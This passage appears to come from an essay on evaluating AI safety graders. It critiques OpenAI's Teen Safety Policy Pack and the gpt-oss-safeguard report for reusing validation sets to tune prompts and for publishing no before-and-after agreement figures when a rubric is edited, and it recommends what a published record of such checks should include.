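OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack* contains one of the few explicit public instructions to repeat a check after an edit. The pack is an official GitHub repository of six written policies for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard graders, covering subjects such as violent content and dangerous challenges. Each policy comes with its own validation set, and the instructions tell developers to run it before they ship any change to the prompt.

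This is good practice, but it doesn't solve two of the problems above. The instructions recommend using the same sets to improve prompts and to test them, so repeated use will inflate the scores. They also encourage developers to adapt the policies to their own products, which can make some of the supplied labels wrong. The instructions set no pass mark, and OpenAI's announcement, *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), gives no figures for agreement between the graders and the labels.

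OpenAI's technical report on the graders, *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), compares them with gold labels, but not before and after an edit. For one test, OpenAI applied its internal policies to a data set from 2022 and adapted one policy to account for later changes, but the report does not give separate results for that policy. No major AI laboratory appears to have published how well a grader agreed with experts before and after an edit to a criterion that the laboratory uses in training.

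A useful published record would identify the exact rubric, grader version and gold set, give results for flip and control cases separately, and include the number of prompts the developers had tried on the test labels. *The Price of Choosing Examples* warns that a developer could report only a few of the tuning rounds, which would make an inflated score look like the result of a clean test.
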